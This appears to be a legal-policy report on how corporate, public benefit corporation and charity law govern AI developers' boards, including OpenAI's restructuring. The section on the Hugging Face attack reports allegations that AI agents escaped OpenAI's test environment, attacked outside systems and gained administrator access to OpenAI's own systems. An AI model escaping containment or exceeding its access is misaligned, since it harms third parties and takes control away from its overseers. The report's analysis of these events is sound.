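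The claims against Boeing's officers failed for a similar reason. Stockholders can therefore rarely enforce an officer's oversight duty unless the board is also compromised.

### Breaking the law for profit

Directors have wide discretion over how to monitor a risk, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law for profit. Holland lists an intent to violate the law among the main examples of bad faith.

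The best-known statement of the rule is "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, wrote it in a case about the coal company Massey Energy, and Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co* quotes it. An explosion at one of the company's West Virginia mines killed 29 miners in April 2010. According to Quimbee's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, government reports blamed the company's chronic failure to follow safety regulations. Stockholders alleged that the board and chief executive had knowingly continued the violations even after an earlier criminal case.

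The stockholders still recovered nothing through the derivative claim. Massey had agreed to sell itself to another coal company, and Strine refused the stockholders' request to block the merger. Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* reports that he thought their oversight claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but were not material next to an $8.5 billion merger. The court later dismissed the derivative claim because the merger had ended the stockholders' right to bring it, according to Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*. The sale of an AI developer could end a derivative suit over its safety failures in the same way.

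The rule may also depend on domicile. Allen Matkins quotes the law professor William Moon, who calls Nevada and the Cayman Islands "corporate lawbreaking havens". If Moon is right, directors of a Nevada company such as xAI face less risk under this rule than directors of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What AI safety statutes add

*Marchand* and the Boeing case both involved products under close safety regulation. Delaware courts are much more reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. A board that overlooked a dangerous model could argue that its case resembled Citigroup's, but that argument is harder to make where a safety statute applies.

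California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

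SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Boeing, by contrast, had no system that brought employees' safety concerns to its board. Directors who receive quarterly reports under SB 53 will find it much harder to claim ignorance.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought it closer to California's law. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Congress could still preempt both laws.

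A $1 million fine would not deter a company from breaking the law if it expected to earn $2 billion from an early launch. But directors who knowingly approved the violation would breach their duty of loyalty, however profitable it was. It is less clear what a stockholder could recover for the company, since the company's only loss might be the fine.

The statutes also let developers set much of the standard they must meet. If a developer's framework promises only "appropriate" testing, its board will rarely know that the company has broken that promise.

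Court judgments against developers may have a similar effect. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube makes consumer safety a mission-critical risk, because boards can no longer dismiss liability for harmful design as an ordinary business matter. This is plausible, but directors get less definite instructions from a verdict than from a statute.

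### How stockholders obtain internal records

Stockholders need specific facts about the board before they sue. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate code lets them inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Boeing's stockholders received more than 44,100 documents, with over 630,000 pages in total. Zurn inferred that any evidence favorable to the directors that was missing from those documents did not exist.

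The 2025 amendments limited most requests to a list of formal records, including board and committee minutes, materials directors received in connection with board action, recent annual financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence. Stockholders must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity". To get records outside the list, they generally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. A court can order substitutes if the company failed to keep minutes or certain other core records.

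The main loss for stockholders is access to emails. In the Boeing case, one director wrote to another after the second crash that they should devote a whole board meeting to quality. Zurn cited this email, which a stockholder today might never see, as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

The amendments have less effect on claims that a board had no monitoring system at all, because minutes that never mention safety can support such a claim. They make it harder to prove that a warning reached the directors informally and that they ignored it.

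### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI removes or omits some safeguards while training and testing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

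California's complaint against OpenAI also alleges similar attacks on other organizations, including on foreign government databases of health information. It alleges that in another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems, and that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations provide little information about what OpenAI's directors knew.

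A stockholder suing the directors would need evidence about the board. The stockholder would struggle to show that OpenAI had no reporting system, because its nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee, but could argue, as in the Boeing case, that the committee did not monitor the risk that mattered. For example, the committee might have reviewed models before release without asking how staff contained them during testing. If the directors received regular reports on containment that turned out to be wrong, the case would look more like *Stone* and would probably fail.

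For a claim based on ignored warnings, the plaintiff would have to show that signs of earlier escapes reached the directors and that they consciously did nothing. Showing that engineers missed the signs or kept them to themselves would not be enough. The claim would depend partly on how many of the 80 incidents happened before July and whether anyone told the board about them.

Directors may face more legal risk from the next escape than from this one, because none of them can now claim to be unaware of the danger. If they investigated and restricted testing, they could defend themselves as the McDonald's directors did, even if another model escaped. If they accepted management's assurances without investigating, they would be in much the same position as Boeing's board between the two crashes.

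The complaint also accuses OpenAI of violating its internal policies. Breaking a company policy is not normally illegal, but SB 53 penalizes large developers that do not follow their published frameworks. If those policies were part of OpenAI's framework and the directors knowingly allowed the violations, the rule from *Massey* would apply.

No stockholder appears to have sued a frontier developer's directors for failing to oversee AI safety. Meta's directors settled a derivative suit during trial in 2025, but it concerned users' privacy. In 2024 Tesla stockholders sued Elon Musk on Tesla's behalf over his founding of xAI, which they saw as a competitor.

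People who say they were harmed have been quicker to sue. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes seven suits over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's system had flagged the shooter's account months earlier for planning gun violence. A safety team urged notifying the authorities, but OpenAI's leaders only deactivated the account. The slides also connect *Raine v. OpenAI* to the McDonald's ruling, because that suit names officers. The connection is loose, since officers owe their oversight duty to the company and an injured family cannot enforce it.

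OpenAI's ownership may partly explain the lack of derivative suits. According to the same slides, the nonprofit holds about 26 percent, Microsoft holds about 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. Many of these owners would lower the value of their own shares by publicizing a safety failure. A public listing would create many more potential plaintiffs.

### Does the duty protect the public?

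The oversight duty exists to protect the company from loss. Zurn acknowledged that it might seem callous to treat Boeing and its stockholders as "another set of victims" of the crashes. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) reports that the directors' insurers, rather than the directors themselves, paid the settlement to Boeing. *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022) reports that the crashes cost the company roughly $22.5 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1 percent of its loss.

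The duty is weakest when the company never has to pay for the harm it causes. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, points out that stockholders often more than recover their investment from companies that never compensate society for dangerous products such as tobacco, asbestos and opioids. If an AI developer's model injures people who cannot sue successfully, the company may have no loss for a derivative suit to recover.

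Still, the monitoring that protects a company often protects the public too. Blue Bell's customers and stockholders would both have benefited from a board that read the listeria reports. The rule against knowingly breaking the law protects the public further because it applies even when the violation is profitable.

The public's gain therefore depends heavily on the law outside the corporation. Strine wants companies to be strictly liable, at least initially, for harm their AI causes, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He would also make parent companies pay when a subsidiary cannot. Both changes would make companies bear more of the public's losses, which their directors would then have a duty to monitor.

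## What the public benefit corporation statute requires

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). The directors of a PBC may openly put safety ahead of stockholders' returns without tying that choice to long-term profit, as an ordinary board must. However, the PBC form doesn't require directors to choose safety, and few people can sue when they don't.

Delaware has offered the public benefit corporation (PBC) since 2013. The rules are in eight short sections, 361 to 368, of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. The general corporate code covers everything else, so a PBC's stockholders elect directors, inspect records and vote on mergers as they would at any other company. Under section 368, the subchapter does not change the law for ordinary corporations. A stockholder of Alphabet would therefore struggle to argue that the creation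 of the PBC bars Alphabet's board from considering the public.

### The benefit in the charter

A PBC's charter must identify the company as a PBC in its heading and name at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The statute's examples include artistic, religious, medical and technological effects. The definition is broad enough to cover both making AI less dangerous and making office software slightly better. Although the benefit must be "specific", the definition does not require it to be measurable.

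Stock certificates and notices of stockholder meetings must mention that the company is a PBC, so investors can't easily claim they didn't know. Section 363 also forbids a merger between a PBC and a nonprofit that has no stock. A nonprofit can still own shares in a PBC, as OpenAI's nonprofit does.

### The duty to balance

Section 365(a) requires the board to run the company in a way that balances:

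- the stockholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The statute doesn't rank or weight these interests, and Section 365(b) makes the duty to balance them easy to satisfy. A director's balancing decision satisfies his or her duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Lawyers call this a safe harbor because it protects directors who meet the conditions from liability.

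Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. An AI developer can therefore name humanity as its beneficiary without giving anyone outside the company a claim against its directors.

Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions. A founder with a billion dollars of shares can therefore count as disinterested when the board weighs a lucrative release against the risk to the public.

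The statute also helps protect directors from damages. A charter can't excuse them from damages for disloyalty or bad faith, but under Section 365(c) a failure to balance isn't treated as either, as long as the director had no conflict of interest. Under the usual charter, a stockholder who proved such a failure could therefore get a court order at most. A charter can instead treat a failure to balance as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. This option gets little attention, but it is probably the simplest way for a developer to make it costly for directors to ignore the duty.

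### The report to stockholders

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it chose to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did.

Some other states require more than Delaware does. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) describes Delaware's provisions as less onerous, since an outside evaluation is optional and the report goes only to stockholders. A PBC's charter or bylaws can require annual reports, publication or third-party certification. At a listed company, a report sent to every stockholder will quickly become public anyway.

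Compliance seems to be poor. Variant cites two studies from 2018 that found benefit corporations' reporting inconsistent and often missing altogether.

### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and Section 367 requires them to own a minimum stake on the day they file. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. At a company listed on a national exchange, they need 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

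For a company worth $100 million, the two amounts are equal. Above that value, a listing lowers the threshold, and for a very large company it lowers it by far more. Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the figures for the company.

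| Company | Value | 2 percent of the shares | Minimum stake to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic while private, May 2026 | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic once listed, at $83 a share | about $1.5 trillion | about $30 billion | $2 million, or 24,097 shares |
| An invented listed PBC | $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |

(The $1.5 trillion includes shares that Anthropic has not yet issued, so 2 percent of its outstanding shares is worth somewhat less than $30 billion.)

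Before the listing, only a handful of founders and very large investors could have met the requirement. Afterwards, 241 people with 100 shares each could meet it together. An advocacy group that wanted to enforce Anthropic's public benefit could buy the necessary stake for about $2 million and sell it later. As long as OpenAI stays private, the nonprofit and Microsoft hold enough stock to sue, but an ordinary employee almost certainly doesn't.

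A plaintiff who meets the minimum shareholding must still satisfy the usual conditions for a derivative suit, which Section 367 leaves in place. One is that the plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the decision, so someone who bought Anthropic's shares at the listing can't bring a derivative suit over a model the company released the year before. The plaintiff must also defeat the safe harbor.

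The minimum stockholding applies only to suits over balancing, so a stockholder who accuses a PBC's directors of failing to monitor a central risk doesn't need $2 million of stock.

### Joining and leaving the form

Until 2020 an ordinary corporation needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to become a PBC or to enter a merger that turned its shares into shares of a PBC, according to the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). A PBC needed the same majority to give up that status.

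House Bill 341, which became law in July 2020, cut all of these requirements to a simple majority of the outstanding shares, as Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains. Unvoted shares count as votes against, which widens the gap between the two thresholds. If holders of 80 percent of the stock vote, a two-thirds requirement means winning 83 percent of the votes cast, compared with just over 62 percent for a simple majority.

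The bill also removed special appraisal rights, which had let stockholders who opposed a conversion demand that the company buy them out in cash at a value set by a court. JD Supra suggests that the prospect of these payments had deterred some companies from converting.

These changes made the form more popular with companies but less useful as a commitment. Stockholders still can't drop the public benefit without the board, but they can elect directors who will propose doing so. xAI, a PBC under Nevada rather than Delaware law, gave up the status within about a year.

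A Delaware charter can restore the two-thirds requirement or set a higher one, but few do. Variant reports that in 2024 Jens Dammann studied all nineteen PBCs then trading on U.S. markets and found that only four required more than a simple majority to weaken their stated mission. Thirteen of the other fifteen required a larger majority to change some other part of the charter, so their founders and investors clearly knew how to protect a term they cared about.

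### The first court ruling

The balancing duty had almost no case law for thirteen years. Courts had given no direct guidance on it before July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco). In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) then dismissed a suit against directors of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

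MPower's loan agreements required it to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment funds that already held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its stock offered $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to convert the debt into shares at a price that ended up at $2.25 a share. Investors had valued the shares at $15.50 in 2021. The conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85 percent and cut the other shareholders' combined stake from 74.5 percent to about 15 percent.

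The board handed the decision to three directors with no ties to the funds. These directors hired their own lawyers and bankers and looked for better offers. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to object and asked for a vote. The three directors approved the deal without a vote, and holders of nearly 30 percent of the stock sued.

Vice Chancellor Cook of the Court of Chancery went through the conditions of the safe harbor. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors were disinterested. They argued that the directors had not looked hard enough for other financing, but this argument concerned only the stockholders' money, and a PBC's directors must also inform themselves about the other two interests. Cook read the sound judgment condition as a ban on waste. Courts very rarely find waste, which requires the company to have received essentially nothing for what it gave up, and MPower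 had received cash that it badly needed.

The plaintiffs eventually argued that the directors had never balanced anything, but they did so too late and without evidence, since they had not used their right to inspect the company's records. Cook put the burden of proof on the plaintiffs, so the directors won without having to show that they had thought about international students at all.

The funds also won. The plaintiffs had accused them of helping the directors breach their duties, but the safe harbor deems those duties satisfied, so there was no breach for them to aid. The charter clause that excuses directors from damages does not give outsiders this protection. Investors who negotiate hard with a PBC may therefore be safer from such claims than those who do the same with an ordinary corporation.

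Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, points out that the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe the kind of company MPower was. The firm also infers from Cook's reasoning that directors might defend themselves by showing that they considered any one of the three interests. A board that studied only profit would then count as informed, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to balance. The firm advises boards to consider all three interests and record doing so. A suit based on board minutes that never mention the public benefit would test the duty much better than the MPower suit did. The Delaware Supreme Court could also still read the statute differently.

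### Two bids for a developer

The ruling gives more guidance on takeovers. Cook held that the *Revlon* duty to get stockholders the best price can't apply to a PBC, because the statute requires directors to weigh other interests as well. In its summary of the ruling, Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises companies on mergers, writes that PBC directors "can and must" balance these interests.

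Courts also review the sale of an ordinary corporation more closely than other board decisions, and Cook left open whether they should do the same for a PBC, under a test he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. That test would require the directors' balancing to be reasonable, while the safe harbor requires little more than that it be rational. None of this decided the case, so later courts are free to disagree with it.

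In a 2014 article that Cook quotes, Leo Strine wrote that under *Revlon*, "Dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered", and that escape from that rule was one of the PBC statute's most important consequences. Frederick Alexander and his coauthors, whom Cook also quotes, were less sure. They thought courts might closely examine how much total value the directors obtained, and defer to them only on how they divided it between stockholders and the public.

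Suppose a developer worth $300 billion receives two cash bids while it is still testing a dangerous model. A rival offers $420 billion and plans to release the model immediately, while another buyer offers $380 billion and promises to finish the tests. If the developer is an ordinary corporation whose board has decided to sell, it has to take the $420 billion. A PBC's board can also take the higher bid, but it can instead accept the lower one and cost its stockholders $40 billion, provided that it studied both offers and had no conflict of interest.

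Some lawyers call this freedom a "sweet pill", by analogy with the poison pill. It works only while the directors keep their seats. PBC status doesn't change who votes, so the rival could buy shares directly from stockholders or ask them to elect a new board. The new board would do its own balancing and might propose to drop the public benefit. PBC directors could respond with an actual poison pill and defend it as a way to protect their mission. Craigslist's directors tried that defense and failed. The statute should make it much stronger, but no court has ruled on the question.

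### Giving up profit

PBC status makes less difference when the company is not for sale. It frees directors from having to connect their decisions to long-term value, but the business judgment rule already protects almost any decision that a conventional board can connect to it.

The board in the earlier example can delay a model for a year at a cost of $2 billion, and so avoid expected losses of $300 million to its stockholders and $10 billion to the world. If the company were a PBC, its directors could record their real reason for waiting, which is to spare other people a much larger loss than the $1.7 billion their stockholders would give up. A stockholder who sued over this decision would very likely lose.

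A stockholder would also very likely lose if the board read the same evidence and released the model. The directors would have weighed the danger against $2 billion of profit and any good the model might do for its users. A court would not ask whether they had balanced these interests correctly, and a decision that earns $2 billion is not waste.

The directors would be more vulnerable to a lawsuit if they had never discussed the danger. Cook thought a plaintiff could conceivably show bad faith where directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance. Even then, Section 365(c) would normally rule out damages. If a court ordered the directors to consider the public benefit, they could do so and still reach the same decision.

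### What listed PBCs have promised

Experience at listed companies gives little idea of how a board would handle such a choice. Veeva, a life sciences software company, was the first public company to convert to a PBC. According to Variant, Veeva's charter promises to make the industries it serves "more productive". Vital Farms, an egg producer, lists six public benefits, including "bringing joy to our customers" and one that amounts to running a profitable business.

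United Therapeutics, a biotech company, promises patients "a brighter future" through new drugs. Variant cites a lawyer who said the company had watered down this language in negotiations with shareholders until the wording could describe almost any biotech firm.

By Variant's count, four listed Delaware PBCs had faced shareholder suits, but none of the suits concerned the balancing duty. The charters suggest that these companies seldom face a conflict between profit and their stated benefit, which is a simpler explanation than that boards balance well, stockholders don't care, or lawyers consider such suits hopeless. Veeva, for example, serves its stated benefit whenever it sells useful software. An AI developer is more likely to face a conflict because it might have to withhold its best model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of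 public benefit becomes costly".

### Permission or obligation

Critics mostly agree that the form does little to bind companies to their stated public benefit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that it relies on statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure, which would do little to stop a company from using the public benefit as a pretext for seeking profit. When OpenAI was reportedly considering a switch to the form in 2024, they warned that the status would be a "fig leaf" if the nonprofit gave up control. Variant adds that no court has ever held a company to its public benefit mission. It wants founders to write missions that a judge could check, such as a promise to release frontier models only after a named safety evaluation.

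Anthropic's filings commit it to the long-term benefit of humanity through the responsible development of advanced AI. Proving in court that it had failed to pursue this aim would be about as hard as proving that an egg company had failed to pursue its stated aim of bringing joy to customers.

These criticisms are right about what the statute can't do, but they count against it only if legislators meant to compel companies to serve the public. If the aim was to let willing directors do so without fear of their own stockholders, the statute works rather well. Simmerman and colleagues conclude from the MPower case that an informed, disinterested board "should have significant protection and flexibility", which is what a director who wants to delay a dangerous model needs.

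A chief executive at a PBC also can't credibly tell a worried safety team that the law requires the company to put its stockholders first. That claim is an exaggeration at an ordinary corporation and plainly false at a PBC. Because the public benefit is part of the charter, directors can't abandon it on their own. By contrast, Google's "Don't Be Evil", which Ortutay notes was in the company's 2004 investor prospectus, never had legal force.

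A stronger duty would also cause problems. If anyone affected by an AI developer could sue it for failing to benefit humanity, some plaintiffs would argue that a new model was too dangerous to release, and others that every month of delay was keeping a cure from patients. The charter would give a judge only a few words about humanity to guide the decision, and the judge could easily order a release that the directors thought reckless.

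Delaware already allows more precise charters, which would avoid much of this difficulty. A developer can name a measurable benefit, require a large majority to change it, publish audited reports every year and make directors liable for failing to balance interests as the statute requires. Its charter can also require more than balancing, as OpenAI did with a stricter clause on safety. These measures are all voluntary, and most make a company harder to finance or expose its directors to more risk, so the developers that most need them may be the least likely to adopt them.

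Even a precise charter leaves enforcement to stockholders, who usually gain when the company puts profit first. Sections 361 to 368 give no role to a regulator or the state's attorney general.

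## How charity law gave two attorneys general power over OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit rather than a PBC, and states supervise nonprofits much more closely than businesses. When OpenAI's leaders planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, the attorneys general of Delaware and California used their power over charities to negotiate for about a year. They obtained 20 concessions without having to prove a case in court, then agreed not to object to a revised plan.

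### Why a charity's assets stay tied to its purpose

A nonprofit can make a profit but has no stockholders to pay it to. Its directors must use its money and property for the purpose in its charter. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

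Directors most plainly violate this duty when they give charitable assets away. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a California case, a nonprofit had allegedly transferred assets to its own members for nothing in return. OpenAI's lawyers argued in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, that OpenAI had done nothing similar, because its nonprofit had always received fair value for what it gave up.

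A fair price resolves only part of the objection. If a charity founded to preserve a particular forest sells it to a logging company at full market price, the charity loses no money but fails in its sole purpose.

In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees made a similar argument. They wrote that although OpenAI is trying to build AGI, its mission is to make sure AGI benefits people, not to build it. On this view, control over how OpenAI develops AGI was worth more to the nonprofit's purpose than any sum it could spend on health care or schools.

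OpenAI could reply that its purpose is broad enough to leave the choice of methods to its directors. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, agrees that the wording could cover many structures, but adds that courts in both states can consider outside evidence of what a charity's purpose means. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2019 that the goal was not to be the ones to build AGI but to make sure it goes well for the world. A judge could have used that remark against a plan that gave up control to build AGI faster.

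States give the attorney general the job of holding a charity's directors to its purpose, because a charity has no stockholders to sue them and its beneficiaries are often too numerous and loosely defined to do so. Courts rarely let members of the public sue, partly because a charity would otherwise face suits from anyone who wanted it to spend its money differently.

A private person can ask to sue in the state's name as a "relator." Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, applied to do this in California. The attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), filed in federal court.

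### Two states and one nonprofit

Delaware has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because the state chartered it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings therefore negotiated on behalf of all people, although she is elected by a state of about a million residents.

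California relies on the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, making nonprofits follow their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets. The Act also covers nonprofits formed outside California if they do business or hold assets in the state, and OpenAI's nonprofit does both.

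California can therefore supervise the directors of a Delaware corporation, even though the internal affairs doctrine favors a single regulator. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations argued in a petition to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the doctrine did not apply. OpenAI's lawyers disputed this in a footnote but chose not to argue the point while cooperating with both attorneys general.

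OpenAI later gave up much of that argument. The memorandum it signed in October 2025 identifies its nonprofit as covered by the Act, and OpenAI agreed that a state court in San Francisco would resolve disputes under it. Under the memorandum, Delaware law still governs the directors' fiduciary duties, so California enforces a standard that Delaware sets. This works well enough while the two attorneys general agree. If Delaware had accepted OpenAI's plan and California had sued to stop it, a court would have had to decide how far California's authority went.

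### The 2019 subsidiary and the 2024 plan

OpenAI's founders first thought donations would pay for their research, but by 2018 the board could see that they would not. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

In 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes with capped returns. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit put some of its assets into the subsidiary and received a capped stake of its own, at a price that OpenAI's lawyers say came from an independent valuation. It also kept full control of the subsidiary's management. The operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

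This arrangement gave the attorneys general indirect power over the whole business. The nonprofit's board ran the subsidiary, so if they could hold the board to the nonprofit's purpose, they could also object to what the subsidiary did.

It also made OpenAI harder to finance. According to its lawyers, many potential investors declined to join recent funding rounds because they could not get ordinary, easily understood shares. Those who did join made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure soon.

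Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit PBC. In December OpenAI announced that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have held shares in the PBC but had no more power than any other minority stockholder.

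Under the plan, the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business. They would still have supervised a very rich charity, but one that no longer controlled an AI developer.

### How OpenAI came to change its plan

Both states investigated the deal. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze it. Mealey's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* reports that the state's attorney general disclosed the investigation in a friend-of-the-court brief. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation lasting a year and a half, which means his office had started before Delaware's.

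Public opposition grew in April 2025. The petition to Bonta went out on April 9, and Not For Private Gain's open letter to both attorneys general followed on April 17. On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC and remove the limits on investors' profits.

OpenAI attributed the change to what it had heard from civic leaders and to its talks with the two attorneys general. Delaware's account mentions only "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. These influences are hard to separate because the letters were addressed to the same officials who did the prompting. But unlike the letter writers, the attorneys general might have had the power to stop the deal themselves.

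The second Not For Private Gain letter (May 12, 2025), whose signatories included the UCLA law professor Michael Dorff, argued that "control" could mean very little because a controlling stockholder can elect a PBC's directors but cannot tell them what to decide. If the nonprofit fired the directors for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same balancing duty and might make the same choice.

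The letter also explained that this mattered to the attorneys general because their authority covers the nonprofit's board, so they can protect the mission only through that board's powers over the business. The group asked them to require a PBC charter that put the mission above every other interest. It also wanted either a nonprofit board with at least its old powers or equally strong and independent enforcement.

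The attorneys general obtained part of this. On October 28, 2025, both announced that they would not object to the restructuring. The most important condition was that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, though they can balance it against profit on other matters. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

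Neither official formally endorsed the deal, though news reports often describe their decisions as approvals. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI left out something material, he could argue that the promise no longer holds.

### If the talks had failed

The attorneys general could have sued to stop the restructuring. The petitioners wanted Bonta to go further and have the nonprofit's assets valued and transferred to charities independent of OpenAI. A court might well have refused such a drastic remedy. But OpenAI's investors had made their money conditional on a prompt restructuring, so even an order that froze the deal during the case could have cost OpenAI a large part of its funding.

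OpenAI could also have kept the 2019 structure and accepted that some investors would stay away, or completed the deal and risked a lawsuit from the states. If sued, its lawyers could have contested California's authority. They could also have argued that the California cases in the petition involved people who had taken charitable assets for nothing or raised money by fraud. The petition compared OpenAI with nonprofit health providers that became businesses in the 1990s, and the lawyers could have rejected that comparison because California has a special statute for health facilities that does not cover AI developers.

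The states therefore risked losing, which would have left them with less power over OpenAI than they seemed to have during the talks. They also had to protect the value of the charity's assets, which were mainly its stake in the business. Driving away OpenAI's investors would have made the nonprofit poorer.

Both sides had reasons to settle. OpenAI badly wanted an ordinary share structure and could give up some control over safety decisions to get it. The attorneys general could let investors have their shares as long as the mission kept some legal force. Bonta also obtained OpenAI's commitment to stay in California. That had little to do with whether OpenAI was honoring its charitable purpose, but he could ask for it because he could delay the deal.

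### What the nonprofit received

After the restructuring, the nonprofit (now called the OpenAI Foundation) held 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Fortune reported that Microsoft's 27 percent was worth around $135 billion. Later share issues appear to have diluted the Foundation's stake to about 22.5 percent and Microsoft's to about 23.3 percent.

The Foundation's stake was larger than outsiders had expected. Press reports in January 2025 put its likely value at $30 billion, or 19 percent of OpenAI's most recent valuation and 9 percent of the valuation it was then seeking. In February, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, a bid that OpenAI's lawyers called a sham. *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, urged the attorneys general to reject a stake of $100 billion.

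It is still unclear whether $130 billion was fair. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit reportedly held only about 2 percent of the equity, but it had the right to all profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI had once promoted those caps as a way to ensure enormous profits from AGI would benefit humanity.

OpenAI has not published full details of the caps, so the example below uses an invented combined cap of $1 trillion for investors and employees. It ignores the nonprofit's 2 percent.

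| Total paid out to all owners over time | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus any shares from the warrant |

On these numbers, the nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in the world, but loses heavily if OpenAI succeeds on the larger scale that the caps were meant for.

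The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, so the warrant would make up some of the loss in the last row. To make up all of it, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26 to 80 percent. OpenAI has described the additional equity as significant but has not disclosed the number of shares.

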